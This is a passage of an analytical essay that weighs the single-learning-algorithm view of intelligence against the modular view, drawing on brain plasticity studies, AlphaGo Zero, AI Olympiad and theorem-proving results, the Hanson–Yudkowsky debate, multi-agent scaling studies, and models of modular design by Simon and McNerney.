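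In the ferrets, the auditory cortex received a new input through surgery and developed an unusual map, so the first two conditions seem to hold. Makin and Krakauer doubt the third, because an animal doesn't need a map of angles to notice a light. That is true, but the ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, which takes more than noticing a light. Their better argument is that the auditory and visual cortex were alike from the start. In both, signals from the thalamus arrive in the same layer, local circuits amplify them, and inhibition between neighbours sharpens the result. The original experimenters had suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer leave open whether vision would have developed if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure and is important for planning.

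This is a good objection to the idea that auditory cortex turns into visual cortex, but it hardly weakens the single-algorithm view, which predicts that different areas will process different inputs in the same way. If Makin and Krakauer's reading is right, at least two major senses share a general method.

Makin and Krakauer's reading of experiments on deaf cats gives more support to specialised parts. Some white cats are born deaf, and they are better than hearing cats at detecting movement and at locating lights far to one side. Researchers cooled small parts of the auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. Cooling the area that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating lights, and cooling another area removed their advantage in detecting movement. Cooling did not affect the vision of hearing cats. Makin and Krakauer infer that the first area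 works out where things are, whichever sense provides the information.

Researchers used cochlear implants, which convert sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, to test whether vision had taken over the auditory area linked to deaf cats' better detection of movement. The area's responses to signals from an implant were about the same in deaf and hearing cats. Some neurons in the deaf cats responded to vision, but many more responded to sound. The area could still process sound even though these cats had never heard anything, which is strong evidence that its basic organisation did not depend on experience.

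Another experiment fits their account less easily. Researchers deafened cats at eight days old and later cooled one auditory area of their brains. The cats lost almost all ability to locate things by sight on the opposite side. The same cooling didn't affect the vision of hearing cats, which had been no better at the task than the deaf cats before cooling. So deafness had made the area necessary for a visual task it doesn't normally support. Makin and Krakauer reply that a few of its neurons respond to vision even in hearing cats, and that deafness only increases their number.

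Two kinds of evidence from children support the view that the brain has specialised parts. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as twelve who had been blind from birth. The children could see some things immediately and experienced common visual illusions, though they may have had a little sight before. Babies who have strokes around the time of birth usually have lifelong disabilities, which would be surprising if any healthy area could learn any job. Language sometimes recovers after damage to the left side of the brain, but it moves to the matching areas on the right, which already play some part in language in most people.

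### Replies and new data since 2023

The main reply is that blind people's visual cortex responds to things that have little to do with seeing. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, had already argued in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) that the visual cortex of people born blind becomes sensitive to the grammar of sentences and the difficulty of equations. After Makin and Krakauer's paper, Saccone, Tian and Bedny restated the case in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024). "Pluripotent" here means able to take on many unrelated functions.

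Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's three conditions as a reasonable test of strict reorganisation. But they don't think stronger versions of existing signals can explain why the response grows as grammar becomes more complex or equations get harder. People whose visual cortex responds more also do better on grammar tasks. There is some evidence that the area contributes to performance. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer object that such pulses spread to other areas, so it is still unclear whether the visual cortex contributes. Even so, language in the visual cortex is the best human evidence for a flexible learner, because it is hard to see what grammar and vision have in common.

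Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, compared scans of 475 infants, mostly a few weeks old, with scans of 30 adults born blind and 50 sighted adults to study how the brain starts out. They measured how closely activity in different areas rose and fell together while people rested. In sighted adults, visual cortex is more in step with areas for hearing, touch and movement than with prefrontal cortex, while the reverse is true in blind adults.

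Although the infants could see, the connections of most of their visual areas resembled those of the blind adults. Their pattern of connections had a correlation of 0.72 with the blind pattern and 0.52 with the sighted one. In the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first arrive, the infants fell between the two adult groups. So blindness probably doesn't create the link with prefrontal cortex, which is there early on and which sight seems to weaken. Makin and Krakauer could call this a latent connection, and Bedny could say that the area hasn't yet been committed to vision. Blindness did seem to keep the links within one side of the brain more than in infants or sighted adults. The study compared different people at different ages, so some of the differences may come from growing up and not from seeing.

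Two other findings make primary sensory areas look less fixed than Makin and Krakauer suggest. For *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex* (2012), Meredith and Allman damaged the hearing of young ferrets and later recorded from 132 neurons in their main auditory areas. Touch activated 72% of them, compared with 1% in ferrets with normal hearing. In 2024, Norman, Hartley and Thaler taught echolocation to 12 blind and 14 sighted people over ten weeks. The training increased the response to echoes in primary visual cortex across the two groups. Makin and Krakauer can explain the second result as a hidden capacity that sighted people also have, but that would still mean primary visual cortex was never a purely visual module.

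The usual layout also seems to depend partly on the usual input. The neuroscientist Ella Striem-Amit and her colleagues repeatedly scanned people born blind and found connection patterns that were stable in each person but differed between people. She told Medical Xpress (2024) that growing up without sight may free the visual cortex for different uses in different people.

Neither camp defends evolved modularity as Cosmides and Tooby describe it. The capacities that Makin and Krakauer consider innate, such as locating things or recognising shapes, are much more general than a program for detecting cheats. They are more like the organs in Yudkowsky's 2002 design, which support many kinds of thinking.

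### Neural reuse

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson developed a similar idea into a theory of the whole brain. In *Neural Reuse* (2010), he argued that each small region performs one fixed operation, but that many abilities use it. Abilities differ mainly in which regions they combine. A new skill such as arithmetic can recruit regions that evolved for something else and still do their old jobs, so it doesn't need its own module or a blank area of cortex. For example, magnetic pulses to one area on the left side of the brain make people worse at both comparing numbers and telling which of their fingers someone has touched.

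Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, memory and mathematics. A typical region was active in nine of the eleven, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each ability has its own region. The result also fits poorly with the idea that cortex starts out blank. If experience alone decided what each region did, we might expect more regions to do a single job.

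Reuse explains why the deaf cats' sound-locating area could also locate lights. It doesn't explain as well how the visual cortex can process grammar, unless someone can identify an operation that vision and grammar both need. The imaging evidence is also less precise than it looks, because each region in the review contained many millions of neurons and averaging over several people blurs the boundaries further. When Fedorenko and colleagues (2011) located the language areas separately in each person, those areas hardly responded to arithmetic or music. Some parts of the brain may therefore be much more specialised than Anderson's figures suggest.

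If Anderson is right, changing one region could improve or damage many abilities at once, even in a brain made of specialised parts.

### How far the brain is a guide to AI

Human general intelligence is a single example. Ferrets and cats inherited their cortex from an ancestor they share with us, so they are not independent evidence. Crows and parrots match apes on some tests of reasoning without a six-layered cortex, so Mountcastle's columns can't be the only way to build a capable learner.

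Brains also evolved under constraints that AI engineers don't face. A human brain has to grow from a single cell and run on about twenty watts. Many animals have to walk or find food soon after birth, before they have had time to learn how, while a language model can train on trillions of words before anyone uses it. Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, so it helps to keep neurons that work together close to each other. Separate regions may have evolved mainly to save wiring, as they do in some simulated networks. Proving that people have innate modules would therefore not show that machines need them. It would be more informative to prove that the brain is one general learner, because that would show that such a learner can work on a modest amount of power.

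The brain is an even poorer guide to self-improvement. Cannell describes a universal learning machine as continuously improving itself, and people find better ways to learn, such as taking notes or testing themselves. These methods change what a person's brain has learned and how the person uses it, but not the rules by which its connections strengthen and weaken. Those rules come from the genes, and nobody can change them by thinking. People also can't copy a brain, alter one region of the copy and keep whichever version works better, as engineers routinely do with software.

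## How capable AI systems have in fact been built

Engineers can remove part of a Go program and see whether the program plays better or worse, which nobody can do with a brain. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contained a good deal of human knowledge about the game, most of which DeepMind removed a year later.

### What AlphaGo Zero left out

AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between people. It used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning, and its engineers gave both networks some hand-made descriptions of each position as well as the stones. It also played fast, random games from a position to see who tended to win. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a version that plays no such random games. It has one network, which takes only the black and white stones as input and learns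 entirely by playing against itself.

1. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are random too.
2. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore likely continuations. It usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
3. After the game, gradient descent adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
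4. The better network makes the search stronger, so the next games are better examples to learn from.

Apart from a small term that stops the weights from growing too large, the third step reduces just this quantity:

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's estimate of that result. For each possible move $a$, $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to the move and $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it. Nothing in the formula is specific to Go. If the network's estimate was 0.2 and it won, the first part is 0.64. If 80% of the search went to one move and 20% to another, while the network gave them equal probabilities, the second part is 0.69. It falls to 0.50 if the network's probabilities change to match the search's 80% and 20%.

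After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After forty days it was also stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee, but needed far more hardware for training. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports five million self-play games over the three days, or about nineteen a second.

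DeepMind then applied almost the same procedure to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes this program, AlphaZero, as "fully generic". In a hundred games against Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. DeepMind used one learning procedure for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, so the network that played Go could not play chess.

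### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that this result favoured his side. He understood Hanson to hold that accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains, yet AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson had also expected progress to depend on components from many companies, but one laboratory built this program from a few simple parts. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky argued that if a better and simpler architecture could do that, very fast gains did not require self-improvement. He admitted that Go is a closed system, and that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo's speed.

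Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He said computer science already had many simple, general tools that outdo people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more. In his experience of software, most problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is harder than finding the right few tools. He thought the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems that are both strong and broad.

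Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson made a prediction about Go programs in the original debate. Yudkowsky's view implied that a good enough architecture could do without human games, and AlphaGo Zero did. But if its speed surprised him too, his theory predicted only part of the result. Hanson's view concerned broad systems, so it was compatible with almost any result in Go. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore doesn't refute his view, but its failure would have done little to support it either.

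Hanson's count of tools seems too dismissive of AlphaZero. People who understood sorting wrote the sorting algorithms, whereas AlphaZero's procedure learned to play three different games by itself. It is a tool for making tools, which is much closer to what the single-algorithm view requires.

AlphaGo Zero still acquired a great deal of knowledge, but from five million games instead of from people. The rules of Go let a computer simulate unlimited games and score each one correctly, and nobody has an equally good simulator for treating patients or running a company. Even programs for more complicated video games relied more on people. DeepMind's StarCraft program began by imitating human players. OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself, but engineers designed detailed rewards for it and scripted some of its decisions.

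### From specialised provers to general models in mathematics

The comparison is more direct in mathematics, because Google DeepMind tried a specialised approach and then a general one at the same competition, the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad sets school students six very hard problems, worth seven points each. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that shared the work that year.

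AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. To give it something to practise on, DeepMind adapted a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each one and learned from every success, using AlphaZero's training method. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry and solved its problem in 19 seconds. A language model suggested useful additions to the diagram, such as an extra point, and a hand-written program worked out what followed from them.

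Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They failed on both combinatorics problems. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, Gemini Deep Think, a language model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit and scored 35 points, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). It read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English. An OpenAI model got the same score. OpenAI credited general-purpose training and more computation per answer, not a "narrow, task-specific methodology", in a statement reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's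 blog.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the problems differed and the 2025 models benefited from another year of progress. Google also gave its model extra training in theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some hints about Olympiad problems. So the model had plenty of specialised content, in Hanson's sense, but it didn't need a separate geometry system or a formal language to reason in. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced the first perfect scores in July 2026.

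Specialised systems persisted after 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that write formal proofs in Lean. One of them solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for American undergraduates, and two solved all 12. But one of those two, Numina-Lean-Agent, uses a general coding model with tools for working with Lean, so even formal proofs did not require a specialised prover.

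The pattern is much the same for research problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent scaffold that translated the proofs in two research papers into Lean. It completed all seven main theorems, which required proving 258 smaller results. Aristotle, a commercial system with its own proof-search model, failed on both papers after tens of hours. *h1* (2026) tested a prover that uses general language models. The prover found formal proofs for five of six problems posed by Paul Erdős. Lean timed out on all sixteen attempts at the sixth, so that failure is only weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

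Researchers then applied general models to unsolved mathematical problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a timeline. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, had solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved around then were easy and had attracted little attention. By 1 August, OpenAI had results from an unreleased model, Astra, on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with a Lean proof for each.

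The hardest cases came late in the year. In ordinary arithmetic, every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. This fails in some larger number systems, and an object called the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. For one large family of number systems, they predicted that the average number of members whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1, is exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for third powers in 1971, but for fifth powers they could not even show that the average was finite.

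Google DeepMind proved a number theory result in December 2026, in a 191-page paper. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), two multi-agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, and the proofs passed Lean's checks.

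In 2024, the general language model prepared practice problems for a specialised prover. By the end of 2026, the general model was producing the mathematics and the specialised program was only checking it.

### Where specialised programs still have the advantage

The checker still matters because its core, a small handwritten program, does one job with near-perfect reliability. A language model can read a 191-page proof but may judge it wrongly.

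Specialised programs also tend to win when the task is narrow and speed is important. Stockfish, a hand-built chess program, lost to AlphaZero. In 2020, its volunteer developers added a small neural network for evaluating positions and kept its fast, chess-specific search. This hybrid then overtook the programs modelled on AlphaZero. The developers later trained the network partly on data from one of those programs, Leela Chess Zero, so some of Stockfish's knowledge came from a more general learner.

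Biology is similar for now. In the binder experiment of August 2026, the Claude models used specialised models to predict folding. This was probably much cheaper than training a language model to do it, and the specialised models had been trained on the right kind of data. For a company that wants a drug, a general model that uses specialised tools well is more useful than one that uses none.

These cases show that a capable system benefits from having specialised programs available, which almost nobody disputes. The modular view needs the stronger claim that a system must contain such programs to be generally intelligent, and the cases don't show that. The general model controls when the chess engine or the folding program runs, and it can usually write a new tool if none exists.

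### Scoring the debaters' predictions

Go and mathematics were not central to the original debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The table covers their other disagreements on which there is now substantial evidence.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense, a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
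| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs converged | Mostly Hanson |
| Would an improved algorithm spread to other systems? | It would stay where it was | It would spread | Hanson |
| Would powerful AI need vast computing power? | Probably not | Yes | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Not much | A great deal | Hanson, except in games such as Go |
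| Would simple designs turn out to be general? | Roughly yes | Doubtful | Yudkowsky, though neither was clear |

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human one. But the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. His defenders can say that a much cleverer program might still fit on an old desktop. They can also say that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, but the small basement project Yudkowsky had in mind would have had to do both.

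Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike, as cars and computers had, and thought this would make parts easier to share. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, now handles text, images and sound in systems from many companies. An improvement to the design can help all of these systems. Engineers routinely adapt a trained network to a new task or train one model on another's answers.

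Sharing is harder when two networks have learned separately. Engineers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if both began as copies of the same trained model. Yudkowsky warned that two AIs that formed their concepts independently would in effect write their thoughts in different languages, and he was largely right about the weights themselves. Large laboratories also train many of their models from scratch.

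AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky on the role of human knowledge, while language models support Hanson. Language models deserve more weight because they are much broader. They learned from a large part of everything people have written, and choosing that material takes a lot of work. Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model lists more people as having worked on data than on architecture. But models now also learn a lot from problems with answers a computer can check, as AlphaProof did, so their dependence on human writing may decrease.

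The last question matters most to the single-algorithm view and is the hardest to score. Yudkowsky has since claimed that he expected simple designs to generalise and that Hanson did not, but his statements in the debate were less definite. He thought an AI with human-level ability in one demanding field would be able to learn many others, which is a prediction about breadth, not simplicity. He also thought that about ten insights were still to be discovered, but a design that depends on few insights can still be complicated, as a rocket is.

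GPT-3 (2020) would have surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky. It was a single network of 96 layers of the same kind, trained only to predict text, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. In 2017 Hanson had proposed judging the question by the complexity of the strongest broad systems. By that standard, the network itself is evidence against his view, though the many details involved in its data and training engineering partly support it. He also suggested that year that human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress. That looks very unlikely now that models often complete work that would take a skilled person a day.

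In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. But he saw that this also weakened part of his own case, because he had expected AI to need recursive self-improvement to get far, and systems were getting far without it. He therefore found it more plausible that the world would spend some time with AI that was very capable but not yet superintelligent.

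Hanson is slightly ahead if the rows are simply counted, but the rows bear on different arguments. Yudkowsky better predicted what the systems would look like, while Hanson better predicted how advances would spread between competitors. That spread makes it harder for one project to get far ahead of the others.

### Teams of agents

By 2026, many AI products had switched from single agents to teams of agents. If a team does much better than a single agent, that might seem to support the modular view after all. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when teams outperform single agents.

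The researchers tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked either as a single agent or in one of four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the problem, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. Each team had the same tools and the same total number of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer steps. The researchers ran 260 combinations in all.

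The second column of the table gives the single agent's average success rate. The other columns give the change relative to that rate, so the centralised teams' gain of 81% in finance means that their success rate was 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for the single agent.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
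| Finding information online | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%, but unusual results in finance raised that average. Without finance, teams did about 15% worse than a single agent.

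The records of the agents' actions explain much of the difference. To judge a company, one agent can read news about regulation while another reads the company's official filings and a third studies its operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and may run out of steps before it has looked widely enough. In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, making a stone wall takes only three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid, and craft. In a centralised team, only one of the three agents did anything necessary. The team assigned another to research the recipe, which takes no time to look up, and the other to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

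Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks rose only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. When the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification no longer helped to predict success.

The study's most interesting finding is that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for today's tasks, though people will presumably set harder ones. But the threshold is approximate. Decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks, where single agents were well above 45%, and teams gained little of the expected benefit on command-line tasks, where single agents were below 45%. The software and command-line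 results also come from only twenty tasks per combination. The full statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of new cases.

The equal budget makes this a good test of organisation, but people often use a team because they want to spend more. A company may be willing to pay for ten times the computation to get the answer today. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined teams of agents of different sizes writing web applications. The amount of text each agent had to process fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose because coordination took more work. The total amount rose throughout. The most efficient size per agent for those tasks is not necessarily the size that produces the best software.

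Mathematical research seems well suited to larger budgets because agents can try different approaches to a proof at the same time, and Lean can reject the ones that fail. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic produced six research papers on 25 November without human involvement after the initial prompt. One proves that a method for factoring large numbers is faster than any earlier method whose speed had been proven. *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) also credits Cogentic with DeepMind's two number theory papers. Nobody has published a comparison with a single Gemini 4 agent given the same computation, so it is hard to know how much of this came from using multiple agents and how much from a better model.

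### Whether many copies of one model support the modular view

A team can be useful even if its members don't have different kinds of intelligence. A hospital employs surgeons and accountants, and nobody concludes that they were born with different learning algorithms. They do at least have different skills after years of separate training, whereas a programmer could instantly swap the roles of two agents with the same weights.

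Dividing the work must still help, since the centralised teams in finance gained 81% on the same budget. Separate agents can each work without material irrelevant to their part of the task, and an agent checking a result may be less likely to defend it if another agent wrote it. Aletheia divides proof-writing into generating, verifying and revising for much the same reason. An agent that watches for other agents' mistakes resembles Minsky's ideas, though he expected the parts of a mind to work on different principles.

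Only the tools in these systems work on different principles from the language model. Gemini writes a proof by predicting text, whereas Lean checks it by fixed rules, and the most impressive results of 2026 used both. This combination is better evidence for the modular view than the number of agents.

When every agent in a team is a copy of the same model, replacing that model upgrades the whole team at once. Hanson did not expect a system with many parts to improve this way. In his example of a thousand modules, doubling the speed of one saves almost nothing. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better on average however the team was organised, so the benefit of a better model doesn't seem to depend on one particular way of dividing the work.

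## Does dividing a system into parts make it easier to improve?

When a company upgrades the model behind a team of agents, that one change makes every agent more capable. It can also break prompts and tools that worked with the old model. How easy a system is to improve depends on how far the benefits and the damage from a change spread. Economists, engineers and biologists studied this long before language models existed. Most of their theory is about damage, which is probably why it tends to favour dividing a system into parts.

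### Simon's watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) compares two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches from 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

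Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts without a call only about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he finishes a unit without a call about nine times in ten. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

The true figure is about half that, as the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer explains in teaching notes for an MIT course, *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996). If the chance of an interruption is $p$, adding the last of $k$ parts takes $1/(1-p)$ tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to assemble the other $k-1$ parts. The average number of steps is therefore

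$$S_k = \frac{S_{k-1}+1}{1-p} = \frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}$$

With $p = 0.01$, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each unit, or 1,174 for the watch, so he is about 1,970 times as fast.

This advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same formula gives 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora. If the phone never rings, Hora is slower, because he has 1,110 pieces to put in place and Tempus has 1,000. Dividing the work adds steps, so it is worthwhile only if interruptions often ruin work in progress.

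Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. The safe has ten dials in both cases, so having parts is not enough; the thief must also be able to test each part separately. Lean similarly lets mathematicians check each step of a long proof before the rest is finished.

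Few real systems divide as cleanly as the safe. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between parts are weak but not negligible. He imagines a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, almost regardless of the other rooms. The rooms take days to even out with one another, and by then one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen. In general, each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends only on the overall state of the others.

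An engineer can therefore improve one part of such a system without knowing the details of the rest. But the parts still affect each other weakly, so a change that passes the tests for its own part may cause problems elsewhere much later.

Saltzer lists several disadvantages of building a system this way. It may need more components, the divisions may rule out something the system has to do, and the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. The last problem is serious for anyone who wants to design the modules of a mind, since nobody knows what the right ones are. Saltzer also stresses that Simon was explaining why the complex systems that survive tend to have parts within parts, and was not telling designers to start with them. Computer networks, for example, began with a flat list of names and adopted nested names later, a pattern that learned modules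 fit better than innate ones.

### How connections slow improvement

The watchmakers know what a finished watch looks like. People improving a technology usually don't, and have to try changes to see which ones help. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model this kind of search. They imagine a technology with $n$ parts, each of which has a cost. The cost could be money, but any measure that adds up across parts will do, such as time or the number of errors. Changing one part affects the costs of $d$ parts, counting the part itself. This number $d$ is the connectivity. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

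1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the $d$ parts that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw new costs for all of them at random.
4. Keep the change if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise discard it.

In the model, McNerney and colleagues also use a number, $\gamma$, to measure how hard it is to improve a single part. The chance that a random new cost is lower than the present cost $c$ is proportional to $c^\gamma$ when $c$ is small. If $\gamma$ is 1, halving the cost of a part halves the chance that the next attempt will improve it further. If $\gamma$ is 2, the chance falls to a quarter of what it was.

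A change that affects $d$ parts succeeds only if all their new costs are low at once, so its chance of success is proportional to $C^{\gamma d}$, where $C$ is the parts' current total cost. For example, suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and each new cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that a single new cost is below 0.1 is then one in ten, but the chance that three add up to less than 0.1 is one in 6,000.

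A successful change removes, on average, a fixed fraction of the present cost. Multiplying the chance of success by the size of the saving gives the average progress per attempt:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -K\,C^{\gamma d}\cdot C = -K\,C^{\gamma d+1}$$

Here $t$ is the number of attempts and $K$ is a constant that gets smaller as the number of parts grows. When costs are spread evenly, the same equation holds for the cost of the whole technology. Dividing both sides by $C^{\gamma d+1}$ and integrating gives $C^{-\gamma d} = \gamma d K t + \text{constant}$. After many attempts the constant hardly matters, so

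$$C \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

Cutting the cost to a tenth requires $10^{\gamma d}$ times as many attempts in total. The table shows what this means when $\gamma$ is 1.

| Connectivity $d$ | Attempts needed for each tenfold gain | Cost after doubling the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 71% |
| 3 | 1,000 times as many | 79% |
| 5 | 100,000 times as many | 87% |

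The figures for a connectivity of 3 are realistic for manufacturing, where costs typically fall by about 20% each time the total number of units produced doubles.

The number of parts does not appear in the exponent, so in the long run having many parts slows improvement much less than having many connections between them. This complicates Hanson's argument that a system with more modules gains less from improving any one. He is right about the early gains. If $d$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, a design with 1,000 parts needs 100 times as many attempts as a design with ten parts to reach its first tenfold gain. But each further tenfold gain multiplies the number of attempts by ten in both designs.

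### Bottlenecks and sudden jumps

Parts of real systems differ in how many other parts they affect. A part can improve when an engineer changes it directly, or when a change to another part happens to lower its cost. Over many attempts, how fast it improves depends on which of these changes affects the fewest parts. The part for which even that change affects the most parts improves slowest, so it eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves.

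McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven parts to show this. One part could improve only through changes that affected four parts, while each of the others could improve through changes that affected two or fewer. The total cost fell quickly at first. Once the other parts were cheap, it stayed level for long periods and dropped suddenly whenever a rare attempt to improve the difficult part succeeded. An AI system would behave in much the same way if 99 of its modules could be improved with little effect on the rest and one could not.

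Hanson expects a system with many parts to improve gradually, and Yudkowsky tends to treat a big jump as a sign that somebody has found something fundamental. In the simulation, all changes are random, yet progress is smooth when several parts are equally slow and jumpy when there is one bottleneck. A jump may therefore only mean that someone has fixed the bottleneck.

### What the model leaves out

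The changes in the model are random, and earlier attempts don't guide later ones. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. The connections also stay fixed, whereas engineers often reorganise a design to reduce them. An AI that was good at reorganising its own code could lower $d$ before trying to improve anything else.

Another limit of the model matters more to the single-algorithm view. The model gives every affected part its own random cost, so a change improves all the parts together only by luck. A better learning procedure might instead give all $d$ parts the same new cost. The total would then fall whenever that one cost was low enough, so the chance of success would be proportional to $C^\gamma$ and the cost would fall as $t^{-1/\gamma}$, as if the parts were not connected. Connectivity therefore slows improvement only to the extent that a change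 has unrelated effects on different parts. If a change affects all the parts alike, a highly connected system is as easy to improve as a modular one, and every success improves the whole system.

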